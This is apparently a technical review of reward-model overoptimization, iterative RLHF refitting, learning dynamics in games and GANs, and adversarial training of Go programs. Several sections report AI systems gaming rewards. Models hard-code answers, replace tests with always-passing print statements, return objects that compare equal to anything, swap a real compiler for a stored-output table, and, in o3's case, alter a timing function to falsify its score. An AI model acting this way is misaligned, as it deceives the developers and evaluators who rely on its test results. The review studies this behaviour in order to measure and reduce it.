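### Smooth curves for reward models

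Optimizing against learned reward models has produced much smoother results. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Its scores, called gold scores, determined the preferred answer in 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these preferences, then optimized a policy against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

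Their measure of optimization is d = √KL, where KL is the divergence of the optimized policy from the initial one. The gain in gold score, R, follows a different curve for each method:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the proxy becomes misleading as the policy moves away from its starting point. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n reaches its highest gain, 1.25, at d = 2.5 and loses all of it by d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy.

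Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models and made 25% of the labels wrong. Scoring each answer by the lowest of five proxies' scores eliminated the decline for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also needed a KL penalty, but with a coefficient of only 0.01, compared with 0.2 for a single proxy. The decline therefore depends on the proxy as well as the optimizer.

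Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of answers is relevant to any given prompt. The gain is then at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

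The M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. A policy's expected gain is at most that of picking the best of these, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. With M = 300,000 and p = 0.01, this limit on the gain stops rising at about 8.7 nats, where it is 4.2σ. Doubling the number of comparisons raises it only to 4.3σ. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the highest gain grew roughly in proportion to √log M.

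These curves track how far a policy has moved rather than how capable it is. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they noted that a small, well-targeted change could greatly alter behaviour at a low KL. They compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gold scores peaked at almost the same KL for both. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that stronger models might bring phase changes that break the trends.

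### What averages hide

On a single prompt, best-of-n always changes in jumps. The chosen answer stays the same as n grows until a new sample beats the highest score so far. Between n = 1 and n = 8,192, the largest value that Aouad and colleagues used, the chosen answer changes about 8.6 times on average. The published curves average over many possible sets of samples, and those from Aouad and colleagues also average over 128 prompts, so the curves would look smooth even though each individual change is abrupt.

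A real refitting loop also does some of this averaging, because a reward model learns from many prompts at once. A smooth curve is therefore good evidence against a switch on most prompts at the same time, as long as that switch would change the gold score.

If the policy replaced one exploit with an equally bad one on every prompt, the true-reward curve would stay flat even though the data for the next refit changed completely. True reward can also fail to show when exploitation starts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment for reward hacking, true reward dropped when cheating began in two models, but only plateaued in two others.

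Averages over actions can be misleading too. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by how much their action probabilities differed from those of a trusted policy. In the merging task, the average difference was larger for a harmful policy than for an acceptable one only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, even though the harmful behavior, stopping a car, is easy to see.

Leaving models out of a comparison can also hide a jump. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played the word game Wordle at six difficulty levels, with the solution in a file that was harder to find at each higher level. The published curves cover only three of the models, whose hack rates fall as the difficulty rises. The other two hacked every game at the easiest level and none at the other five levels.

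### When exploits appear during training

Training runs show when a policy starts to exploit a fixed proxy. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs, using a flawed set of tests as the reward. The tests allowed three known exploits, one of which was to return an object that compares as equal to any expected value. The share of programs that passed a complete set of tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. The share of outputs that hacked the reward rose above 25% at about step 164 and levelled off near 65%.

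With the same training, the final hack rate was 8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for one with 7 billion and 65% for one with 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues call this pattern threshold-like, but three sizes are too few to distinguish a jump from a steep but continuous increase.

Exploitation can also rise rapidly during training without a jump. Suppose a policy initially uses an exploit in one of every 10,000 answers, and each update multiplies the odds of the exploit by 1.1. Its use stays below 1% for the first 48 updates, then reaches 50% at update 97 and 90% at update 120. Developers who check the policy every hundred updates would see almost no exploitation at one check and frequent exploitation at the next.

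In the same example, if a refit had lowered the exploit's lead in score by 20%, the policy would use the exploit in 14% of answers after 97 updates, instead of 51%. After 200 updates, it would use the exploit more than 99% of the time with or without this change. Sensitivity to this change in the proxy is therefore highest if training stops near the onset, and almost zero if training continues long enough.

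Real onsets also vary by chance. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 runs in which language models learned to solve programming problems, and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the outputs were hacks. A higher initial hack rate did not always lead to an earlier onset. Runs with identical settings varied so much that the median onset of five runs differed from that of five others by 24% on average. A simulator that tracks the probability of each behaviour on each prompt had an error of only 11%. Comparing two proxies would therefore take many runs of each to separate the effect of the proxy from chance.

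The onset also depended on details of the training procedure. Generating more answers per prompt tended to make the onset earlier, probably because a rare exploit then has more chances to appear and earn a reward. If an exploit occurs once in 1,000 answers, the chance of it appearing at least once is 1.6% with 16 answers and 6.2% with 64. Four prompt orders that Deng and colleagues chose with their simulator delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four standard orders.

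Exploitation can also disappear for a while and return in another form. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed. From about step 10 to step 25 they went back to solving the problems, and then they began replacing the tests with print statements that always passed. Both models did this in all five repetitions. Data collected for a refit after 20 steps would look quite different from data collected after 40, although the proxy had not changed.

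### Stronger coding agents

Studies of finished coding agents have found conflicting results on whether stronger models exploit tests more. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed tests to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more on tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one version, but on only 2.9% of the shorter problems taken from another benchmark.

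Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *SpecBench*. Their agents built 30 programs, ranging from a small text parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. All models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden pass rates was smaller for stronger models. The larger gaps mostly came from features that failed in combination, and deliberate exploits were rare, so the gap reflects a lack of skill more than a tendency to cheat.

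The two trends are compatible even if both studies measured only deliberate cheating. Let s be the chance that an agent finds an honest solution, and c the chance that it cheats if it doesn't. The rate of cheating is then

(1 − s)c

Suppose a weak model has s = 0.4 and c = 0.2, and a strong one has s = 0.9 and c = 0.5. On ordinary tasks the weak model cheats 12% of the time and the strong one 5%. On impossible tasks s is zero, so the rates are 20% and 50%.

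Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) give an example in *EvilGenie* of how much it matters whether an honest solution is available. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers in 0.7% of ordinary problems but in four of nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers. Across a wider set of models, they found no significant trend in hacking over time, although hacking declined among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that hacking may have moved to harder tasks than those in their benchmark.

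| Benchmark | Can an honest agent pass? | What it measures | Result for stronger or newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | No | Passes on contradictory tests | Generally more cheating, but less in newer Claude models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Visible minus hidden pass rate | Smaller gap |
| Gabor and colleagues | Usually | Hard-coded answers and altered tests | No clear overall trend |

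Training and instructions also affect c. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88.5% of the tasks and never used an exploit, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used one 13.9% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, compares that 13.9% with the 0.6% rate of DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning. This suggests that training affects exploitation independently of model size. Instructions had an even larger effect in one experiment by Zhong and colleagues, where GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time under loose instructions but only 1% of the time when told to stop and report flawed tests.

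The evaluation organisation METR has also reported exploits by frontier models. For instance, OpenAI's o3 altered a timing function to falsify its score. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against inferring an effect of scale from METR's exploit rates, because they depend on the tasks and the software around each model, and the models also differ in training.

More search also strengthens an optimizer, but Zhao and colleagues found that it did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores. One search first produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It then switched to a 2,900-line table of stored outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The behaviour changed completely while the proxy, the visible tests, stayed fixed. But the table led by 44 percentage points on those tests, so a small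 change to them would not have reversed the choice.

### Changing the proxy during training

Beigi and colleagues came closer to measuring sensitivity because they also changed the proxy. At about step 180, when 40% of outputs were hacks, they copied the policy and continued training each copy with a different reward. Three of these rewards each blocked two of the three exploits. After 60 more steps, the remaining exploit appeared in 49% to 61% of outputs, depending on the exploit, and made up at least 85% of successful hacks.

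Two of these rewards gave honest programs identical scores and differed only in which exploit they still rewarded. Judging by the successful hacks, the resulting policies behaved differently in about half of their outputs. If we measure the distance between two rewards by their disagreement on honest programs, the distance here is zero and the sensitivity is infinite. If we instead use the largest difference in any score, the rewards are as far apart as they can be, since an exploit could earn full reward under one and nothing under the other, so the change in behavior is unremarkable.

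Another copy trained on the complete tests, and its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. When the flawed tests returned after 80 steps, its hack rate climbed back to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. The policy had kept its ability to recognise exploits while its hack rate was low. Its response to the same proxy therefore depended on its history, which a memoryless distribution map cannot represent.

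Zhao and colleagues also changed the proxy by adding visible tests that combined several features. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates fell from 35 to 9 percentage points for a database program, but rose by 25 points for a compiler and hardly changed for several other programs. A change in this gap does not measure how much the new programs differed from the old ones.

Both experiments made large changes to the proxy, such as removing a whole exploit or adding a new kind of test. Distinguishing a steep response from a discontinuous one would require measuring behaviour across many small changes in the score.

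## Experiments that run the refitting loop

In the credit simulation of Perdomo and colleagues, refitting converged at sensitivities far above the limit in their theorem, but the simulated applicants were designed to respond gradually. Experiments with language models use a stronger, less predictable responder, but most have run for only a few rounds.

### The simulated lender

The lender in the simulation predicts default with a logistic regression on ten features. Applicants can change three of them: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open, and how many real estate loans they have. After each deployment, every applicant moves these features from x to x − εθ, where θ now stands for the model's weights on the three features. Their default outcomes stay the same. The lender then refits the model on the shifted records of all 18,357 applicants.

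Perdomo and colleagues add a quadratic penalty to the loss, which gives a γ of 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054. Since β is at least 2, the limit on ε is no higher than 0.027, and only one of the values they tried, 0.01, was below it. They report that refitting converged within a few rounds for small ε and failed for large ε. Repeated gradient descent also converged when ε was small, even though its stricter limit was below every value they tried. In the later tests by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, exact refitting converged on the same simulator even at ε = 100.

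In a version with only two features, both open to gaming, refitting at a large ε swung back and forth between models. Self-defeating feedback produces this kind of overcorrection.

### Why the limit is so low

One reason is that γ includes only the penalty's curvature. Log loss adds up to 0.25 in the direction of a feature with a variance of 1. The added curvature is close to 0.25 when predictions are near 50%, and many should be, since 45% of the borrowers defaulted. The true curvature may therefore be several times γ.

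A second reason is that β describes the worst single record. When an applicant's features change, part of the resulting change in the gradient is proportional to the prediction error, which is positive for some applicants and negative for others. These changes largely cancel across the population, but the theorem must also hold when they all add up.

The third reason is specific to this simulation. All applicants move by the same amount in the same direction, so the differences between them, which the lender uses to tell good risks from bad ones, stay the same. If the regression had an unpenalised intercept, the intercept could absorb the entire shift. The weights would not change after the first refit, and the model would settle after two refits at any ε. But Perdomo and colleagues penalise every parameter, so a large enough shift still affects the weights.

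An example with one feature shows how large ε can be before that happens. Suppose the feature and the outcome both have a mean of zero, the feature has a variance of 1, and their covariance is c. The model has no intercept and uses squared loss. If everyone shifts the feature by −εθ, its average square rises to 1 + ε²θ², and the best new weight is

G(θ) = c/(1 + ε²θ²)

Refitting converges from every start if ε is below 2/c. With a weakly informative feature, say c = 0.05, the limit is 40. At ε = 50, refitting can alternate forever between weights of 0.04 and 0.01. A lender can therefore tolerate a very large ε if the features that applicants can change predict default only weakly, because their weights stay small. The theorem's limit does not account for how well these features predict default.

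Raising ε makes the simulated applicants game more, but they never change their behaviour abruptly, so the experiment doesn't show how a responder that switches between behaviours would act. The experiment also gives every applicant the same ability to game. That ability varied widely among people in the Kenyan field experiment, and such differences caused the swings in the earlier example of a gamed feature.

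### A neural network with rejected applicants

Mofakhami and colleagues used the same credit data to test their theorem for neural networks. The simulated bank follows the rule described earlier, rejecting an applicant whose predicted risk is f(x) with probability f(x) + δ. A rejected applicant keeps the same label and fixed features, such as income, but gets new values for the features people can manipulate, copied from another randomly chosen record. The classifier has one hidden layer of six units. The theorem requires δ above 0.5 for a convex class of prediction functions and above about 0.67 for other classes, such as networks of a fixed size.

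| δ | Chance of rejection | Factor, convex class | Factor, non-convex class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% to 100% | 9 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 40% to 100% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 70% to 100% | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 90% to 100% | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Refitting converged at 0.7 and 0.9, as the theorem predicts, and it also converged with hidden layers of 8, 16 and 32 units. The theorem doesn't predict whether refitting converges at 0.1 and 0.4, so no result there could have contradicted it.

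The two successful tests were easy. At δ = 0.9, the bank rejects at least 90% of all applicants whatever the model predicts, so the model can change an applicant's chance of rejection by at most 10 percentage points. Most of the shift in the data would occur whichever model the bank used.

The theorem's factor is infinite at δ = 0, but this responder still reacts mildly there. Suppose there is a single yes-or-no feature, half the applicants have it, and the default rate is 80% with it and 20% without it. If the bank starts by predicting 80% and 20%, the next three refits give 71% and 38%, then 66% and 38%, then 67% and 37%. After that, the predictions stay the same to the nearest percentage point. The feature becomes less informative because rejected applicants switch groups and keep their labels.

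Replacement features always come from existing records, and no kind of record can more than double its share of the data, so no setting of δ can simulate a policy that discovers a new exploit.

Khorsandi and colleagues repeated this simulation with pooled data, averaging 500 runs for each method. The benefit of pooling described earlier was still visible after 50 rounds. They measured how much a model's loss changes when applicants respond to it. That change is also small when successive models are similar, so a slow-moving loop would score well even if it were still far from a stable point.

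### Four rounds of RLHF

Wolf and colleagues ran the RLHF loop described in the first section, with a policy of 410 million parameters and 1,000 instructions in each of the four rounds. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters, the gold model, stood in for human judges. Each new proxy had 70 million parameters, and the policy trained against it for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every configuration with eight different random seeds.

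The KL coefficient was 10⁻⁴, so a policy that moved 200 nats from its starting point lost only 0.02 in reward. Policies did move that far, and in the first round their gold scores collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero. This is overoptimization, in which further training on the proxy lowers the true reward. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at large distances, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most methods gained little after the third round, and every configuration still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

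Keeping the comparisons from all rounds helped most between 50 and 200 nats, but it also gave the fourth proxy 4,000 comparisons to learn from instead of 1,000. When Wolf and colleagues instead sampled 1,000 comparisons from all rounds, the policy did only slightly better than with the newest 1,000. Most of the benefit of pooling therefore seems to come from the extra data rather than from the damping effect of old data.

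Combining the proxies from different rounds was less useful. Averaging their scores or their parameters did about as well as using the latest proxy alone. But by the fourth round, using the mean or the lowest of the scores from larger proxies, with 160 million parameters, came close to the results of pooling.

The starting policy made a large difference, and restarting from the original model in every round was the most reliable choice. When each round instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy, meaning that after long training the policy's answers varied too little for it to find better ones. This is closer to the opposite of a jump, since the reward model improved but the policy could not improve with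 it.

They also tried a form of damping, starting each policy partway between its predecessor's first and last versions. Average scores then improved steadily, but the runs that had overoptimized most still did not recover.

### What four rounds can establish

A narrowing gap between proxy and gold scores is weak evidence of convergence. If each refit multiplied the distance from a stable point by 0.95, 81% of the original distance would remain after four rounds. If the factor were 1.05, the distance would grow to 122% of the original. Variation between runs could easily hide that difference. The scores also don't measure how far apart successive reward models were, which is what the theorem concerns. Even at this scale, four rounds took about 35 hours on one high-end GPU, so a hundred would take over five weeks for each run.

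The gold model makes the task easier in one respect, because its ranking of a given pair of answers never changes. Human judges disagree with each other and change their minds, so the target can change. The gold model also defines what counts as good, so if an answer exploited an error in the gold model, the experiment would record it as an improvement.

The policy had 410 million parameters, so it could carry out few exploits, and in that sense it was a weak optimizer. The tiny KL penalty did little to restrain it, so the temperature was probably low enough. Wolf and colleagues justify the small policy by citing Gao and colleagues' comparison of policy sizes, which covered only two sizes.

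### Larger policies and longer loops

Running more rounds can change an experiment's conclusion. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) ran five rounds with a 7-billion-parameter policy and labels from GPT-4.1. Training amplified an unwanted bias in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth, with some loss of answer quality. Stopping after three rounds would have made refitting seem useless against the bias.

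In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) ran much longer loops with artificial policies that output a list of numbers, y. True quality is 10 at one target output and falls towards zero in every direction away from it.

In the simplest version, which ran for 300 rounds, y has 50 numbers and only the first three affect quality. The reward model is linear, with a score of w·y, and a penalty of 0.1‖y‖² stands in for the KL penalty. The exact best response to this reward is y = 5w, which changes smoothly with w. Even so, the policy relied more and more on the 47 irrelevant numbers, and true quality fell.

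The failure comes from the reward model, which cannot represent a peak. The target is 2 for each of the three relevant numbers, so an exact optimizer reaches it when each weight is 0.4. With those weights, the reward model predicts a quality of 2.4 at the target, where the true quality is 10. The next refit therefore raises the weights and pushes the policy past the target.

A second version ran for 4,000 rounds with a small neural network as the reward model. Each round, the policy took 15 gradient steps and the reward model trained on the last 50 outputs, five of them new. The policy approached the target at first, then drifted away from it. Its plotted path also showed oscillations that did not appear in true quality, so a developer who tracked only quality would have missed them. The policy's step size shrank fiftyfold over the run, so the policy would have slowed down even if the loop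 were unstable.

Gauthier and colleagues largely fixed the problem either by widening the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 units to 256 or by training the small reward model on all past outputs. Extending the small model's memory from 1 output to 500 did not reliably help. Neither successful change limits how sharply the policy responds to a given change in its score, so the failure seems to have come mainly from errors in the reward model. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest the same, since larger proxies and more data also helped there.

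Gauthier and colleagues also checked strong convexity directly by measuring the curvature of the reward model's loss at 81 points during a run of the 4,000-round loop. At every point the loss curved downward in at least one direction, with a curvature as low as −10.2. The original convergence theorem, which requires strong convexity, therefore did not apply, even though this network has only about 1,400 parameters.

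The proposed remedy is to make the policy account for how its outputs will change the next reward model. In the version tested most, the policy loses reward for outputs that the reward model overrates and gains reward for those it underrates. This kept the artificial policies close to the target, but it requires knowing each output's true quality. A practical version estimates the reward model's error from the last refit. If an answer's score has just fallen, the reward model was probably overrating it.

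The experiment compared both versions with ordinary refitting over 500 rounds on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers to one prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. The judge was a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B. Another language model then compared the final policies' answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness. Excluding ties, the version with access to the judge's preferences beat ordinary refitting 63% of the time, and the practical version beat it 55% of the time.

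These 500 rounds involved less optimization than one might expect. The models updated their parameters only once every four rounds, 125 times in all, and choosing the best of eight answers moves the distribution of answers by at most 1.2 nats. The comparison also covers only the final policies, so it does not show whether any of the loops had settled.

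## Cycles in games, GANs and adversarial training

Training loops that refit a language model's reward model have been too short to show whether they converge. Researchers know more about games in which two learners keep adapting to each other. They can solve small games exactly, and they have used much larger ones to train image generators and Go programs.

### The game xy

Suppose one player chooses x to minimize the product xy, and the other chooses y to maximize it. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). In a proxy-reward loop, x could be the excess reward for an exploit and y the policy's use of it, each measured from its equilibrium value. The policy raises y when x is positive, and the developer lowers x when y is positive.

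If both players follow their gradients continuously, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x. The squared distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0), x² + y², then changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy, which is zero, so the players circle forever. Their average position over a full circle is the equilibrium, but they never get closer to it.

Actual training takes steps of some size η. If both players step at the same time,

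x_new = x − ηy

y_new = y + ηx

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) shows that each such step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, one circuit around the equilibrium takes about 63 steps and ends 37% farther from it. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it, and the average positions diverge too. If the players take turns, so that y responds to the new x, their distance from the equilibrium stays bounded. They still don't converge, but their average position does, with an error that shrinks like 1/t after t steps.

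One remedy is *extrapolation*, in which each player works out where an ordinary step would lead, then updates its current position using the gradient from that point. With η = 0.1, this halves the distance to the equilibrium about every 139 steps. Gauthier and colleagues applied a similar idea by making the policy anticipate the next reward model.

Adding curvature to the losses also stops the circling. If the first player has an extra loss of (γ/2)x² and the second an extra loss of (τ/2)y², then γ is the strong convexity of the model's loss and τ acts as a temperature. With γ = τ = 0.5, simultaneous gradient steps converge for any η below 0.8. But if the players take turns moving all the way to their best responses, y becomes 2x and the new x is −2y, or −4 times the old one, so play diverges. Best responses converge only if γτ is above 1, which is the condition in the convergence theorem,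 since the sensitivity is 1/τ. Small enough gradient steps converge as long as either γ or τ is positive.

### Endless cycles with vanishing regret

Other games also produce this circling. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) study zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player continuously picks the mix of actions that would have maximised its total payoff so far, minus a convex penalty. If the game has an equilibrium that gives every action some probability, as matching pennies does, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds whichever convex penalty each player uses.

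The proof tracks the differences between the actions' total payoffs. The motion preserves volume in the space of these differences, so a region of starting points cannot shrink to a single point. A function of the players' positions also stays constant, as x² + y² does above, which keeps play from drifting away permanently. In zero-sum games without such an equilibrium, play can converge only if the equilibrium is unique and involves no randomness.

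Each player's average regret still falls at a rate of 1/t. Low regret is therefore weak evidence that play converges. Similarly, a mixture of models can be stable while the individual models keep changing.

The penalty does not stop the cycles, because the total payoff keeps growing. After time t, the penalty's weight relative to the average payoff is only 1/t, so the effective temperature falls towards zero. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, prove that a smooth form of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, does converge in zero-sum games if the temperature, or exploration rate, stays fixed at any positive value. It reaches the unique *quantal response equilibrium*, where every player responds to the others with some randomness and favours better actions.

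### How sharp a response can be

In games that are not zero-sum, a small positive temperature τ may not be enough to ensure convergence. Economists usually state the condition in terms of the *intensity of choice*, 1/τ.

*A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) adds a choice of forecast to the cobweb model. Each season, farmers either use a free forecast, that the last price will continue, or pay for a perfect one. They choose by the logistic rule, based on recent profits. In a numerical example from *Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Hommes, 2005), the perfect forecast costs 1 and supply responds to price 2.7 times as steeply as demand. The price would swing more and more widely if everyone used the free forecast, and it stays steady only if at least 31% of farmers buy the perfect one.

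At a steady price, the paid and free forecasts are equally accurate, so only the fee matters, and the share of farmers who buy the forecast is 1/(1 + exp(1/τ)). This share drops below 31% when τ falls below 1.29. The price then alternates between two values, and at τ = 0.2 it is chaotic. When the price is near its steady value, most farmers stop paying for the forecast. The price swings then grow until the forecast is worth its fee, and so many farmers buy it that the price moves back toward its steady value. Developers could cause a similar cycle if they dropped a resource-intensive check whenever an exploit became rare.

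Sharper responses do not always make the swings worse. With τ = 0 and no noise, the swings grow until one exceeds about 1.22. Every farmer then buys the perfect forecast, and the price reaches its steady value exactly and stays there, though any small shock would restart the swings. If the perfect forecast is free, the steady price is stable at every temperature.

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, study typical games instead of a single market. They generated two-player games with random payoffs and 50 possible moves per player. Players keep a running score for each move, forget a fraction α of it every round, and choose moves with probability proportional to exp(b × score). If payoffs settle, each move's score converges to its payoff divided by α, so players choose moves by a softmax over payoffs with temperature α/b.

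Galla and Farmer derive equations for the temperature at which play becomes unstable in very large games. When the two players' payoffs are unrelated, this threshold is √e (about 1.65) times the standard deviation of the moves' payoffs against an opponent who plays every move equally often. In zero-sum games the threshold is zero, which agrees with the result of Leonardos and colleagues.

| Setting | Play settles | Play cycles or becomes chaotic |
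|---|---|---|
| Choice of price forecast | τ above 1.29 | Two-value cycle just below 1.29, chaos at 0.2 |
| Random games, unrelated payoffs | τ above 1.65 | τ below 1.65 |
| Random zero-sum games | Any positive τ | No positive τ |

In the most irregular simulations, a move could have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² for a long time and then suddenly become common. Galla and Farmer also cite experiments with human players, whose behaviour fits a ratio α/b of about 0.03. This ratio could put the players in the chaotic range unless the game is close to zero-sum, but it varied a lot between games, and the players had only a few moves to choose from.

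These thresholds concern players who choose among separate actions, but *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) finds the same change of behaviour in performative prediction. In its model, one or more predictors forecast an outcome that moves in the opposite direction to their forecasts, and the response is linear, so it never jumps. The predictors converge to a stable point, which here is also the performative optimum, if their learning rates are small enough relative to their combined influence on the data. For any fixed learning rate, a large enough influence can produce chaos, even with a single predictor. Paths from some starting points then repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again.

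### GANs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. The generator trains to get a good score from the discriminator, which therefore resembles a reward model that developers refit after every few policy updates.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces GAN training to one parameter each for the generator and the discriminator. All real data sit at 0, the generator always outputs the number x, and the discriminator gives x a score of wx. The generator tries to raise this score and the discriminator tries to lower it. If x starts at 1 and w at 0, the discriminator makes w negative, which pushes x down towards 0. But w is most negative when x reaches 0, so x overshoots and the process repeats with the signs reversed.

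Near the equilibrium, this game reduces to the earlier game xy. Mescheder and colleagues prove that x² + w² stays constant under continuous training and that simultaneous steps of any size move the players away from the equilibrium. Even when the generator is exactly right, nothing pulls w back to 0.

A *gradient penalty* supplies that pull. It charges the discriminator for the steepness of its score, which in the example adds (γ/2)w² to its loss. Under the standard log loss, the eigenvalues that govern training near the equilibrium are

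−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1/4)

The eigenvalues have negative real parts for every positive penalty weight γ, so training with small steps converges. With γ = 0.1, each circuit around the equilibrium brings the players about 47% closer to it. At γ = 1 the rotation disappears. A much larger penalty slows convergence, because the slowest part of the error shrinks at a rate of 0.5 when γ = 1 but only 0.06 when γ = 4.

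For GANs in general, Mescheder and colleagues prove that training with such a penalty, on either real or generated data, converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium. The proof requires that the generator can reproduce the real data, that the discriminator can detect any deviation from it, and that the steps are small. Unlike a quadratic penalty on a credit model's parameters, this penalty does not move the equilibrium, because the discriminator is flat there, which makes the penalty zero. On large image collections, generators trained without the penalty soon produced only a few kinds of image, but training with it remained stable.

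*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) builds a simplified GAN, R3GAN, on this kind of guarantee. R3GAN penalises the discriminator's steepness on both real and generated images. It also compares real and generated images in pairs, much as a reward model learns from pairs of answers (*Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets*, 2025). The combined loss provably converges near the equilibrium, but the proof doesn't cover a start far from it, which is where training begins. With this loss, the developers could drop many of the improvised tricks that earlier GANs needed, and the results were competitive with the best models of similar size.

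The discriminator can jump too. In a Wasserstein GAN, the discriminator's score can rise or fall only at a limited rate as its input changes. In the one-parameter example, the best w switches between −1 and 1 as soon as x changes sign, and training with a fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step generally fails to converge. WGAN-GP, a popular variant, also fails on this example, but Mescheder and colleagues note that others have used it successfully, so a GAN can evidently produce good images without a guarantee that its training converges.

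### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that beats it by getting it to form a ring of stones that it wrongly evaluates as safe. The attacker won 97% of games against one version of KataGo but loses to amateurs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove this weakness with nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.

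KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time, and its final version still beat all the earlier attackers. But the final attacker won 42% of games against that version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. About 64 is enough for superhuman play. Tseng and colleagues also trained a new attacker that had never played against the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the computation used for KataGo. It won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096.

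Tseng and colleagues tested two other defences. For one, KataGo's developer had added positions from known attacks to its regular training. For the other, the team built a new program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nine rounds, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
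| Nine rounds, fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Known attacks, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known attacks, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

New winning strategies kept appearing, but most were variations on the old one. All the attackers in the nine rounds used a ring, and they differed in its size, its location and the stones inside it. Human players find these differences minor and can defend against all the variations about equally well. An attacker with a different strategy got the December 2023 version to give away two stones. This attacker won 91% of games when its opponent searched 512 positions per move, but did less well against deeper search.

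KataGo kept beating old attackers, in part because its training data included games from every round, like the pooled data in earlier sections. This differs from the cycling in the game xy, where old strategies become effective again. The attackers needed only a small variation, not a jump to a distant strategy, because KataGo had not learned the general idea of a ring. The failure therefore came from errors in the defender's model, as it seems to have in Gauthier and colleagues' loops.

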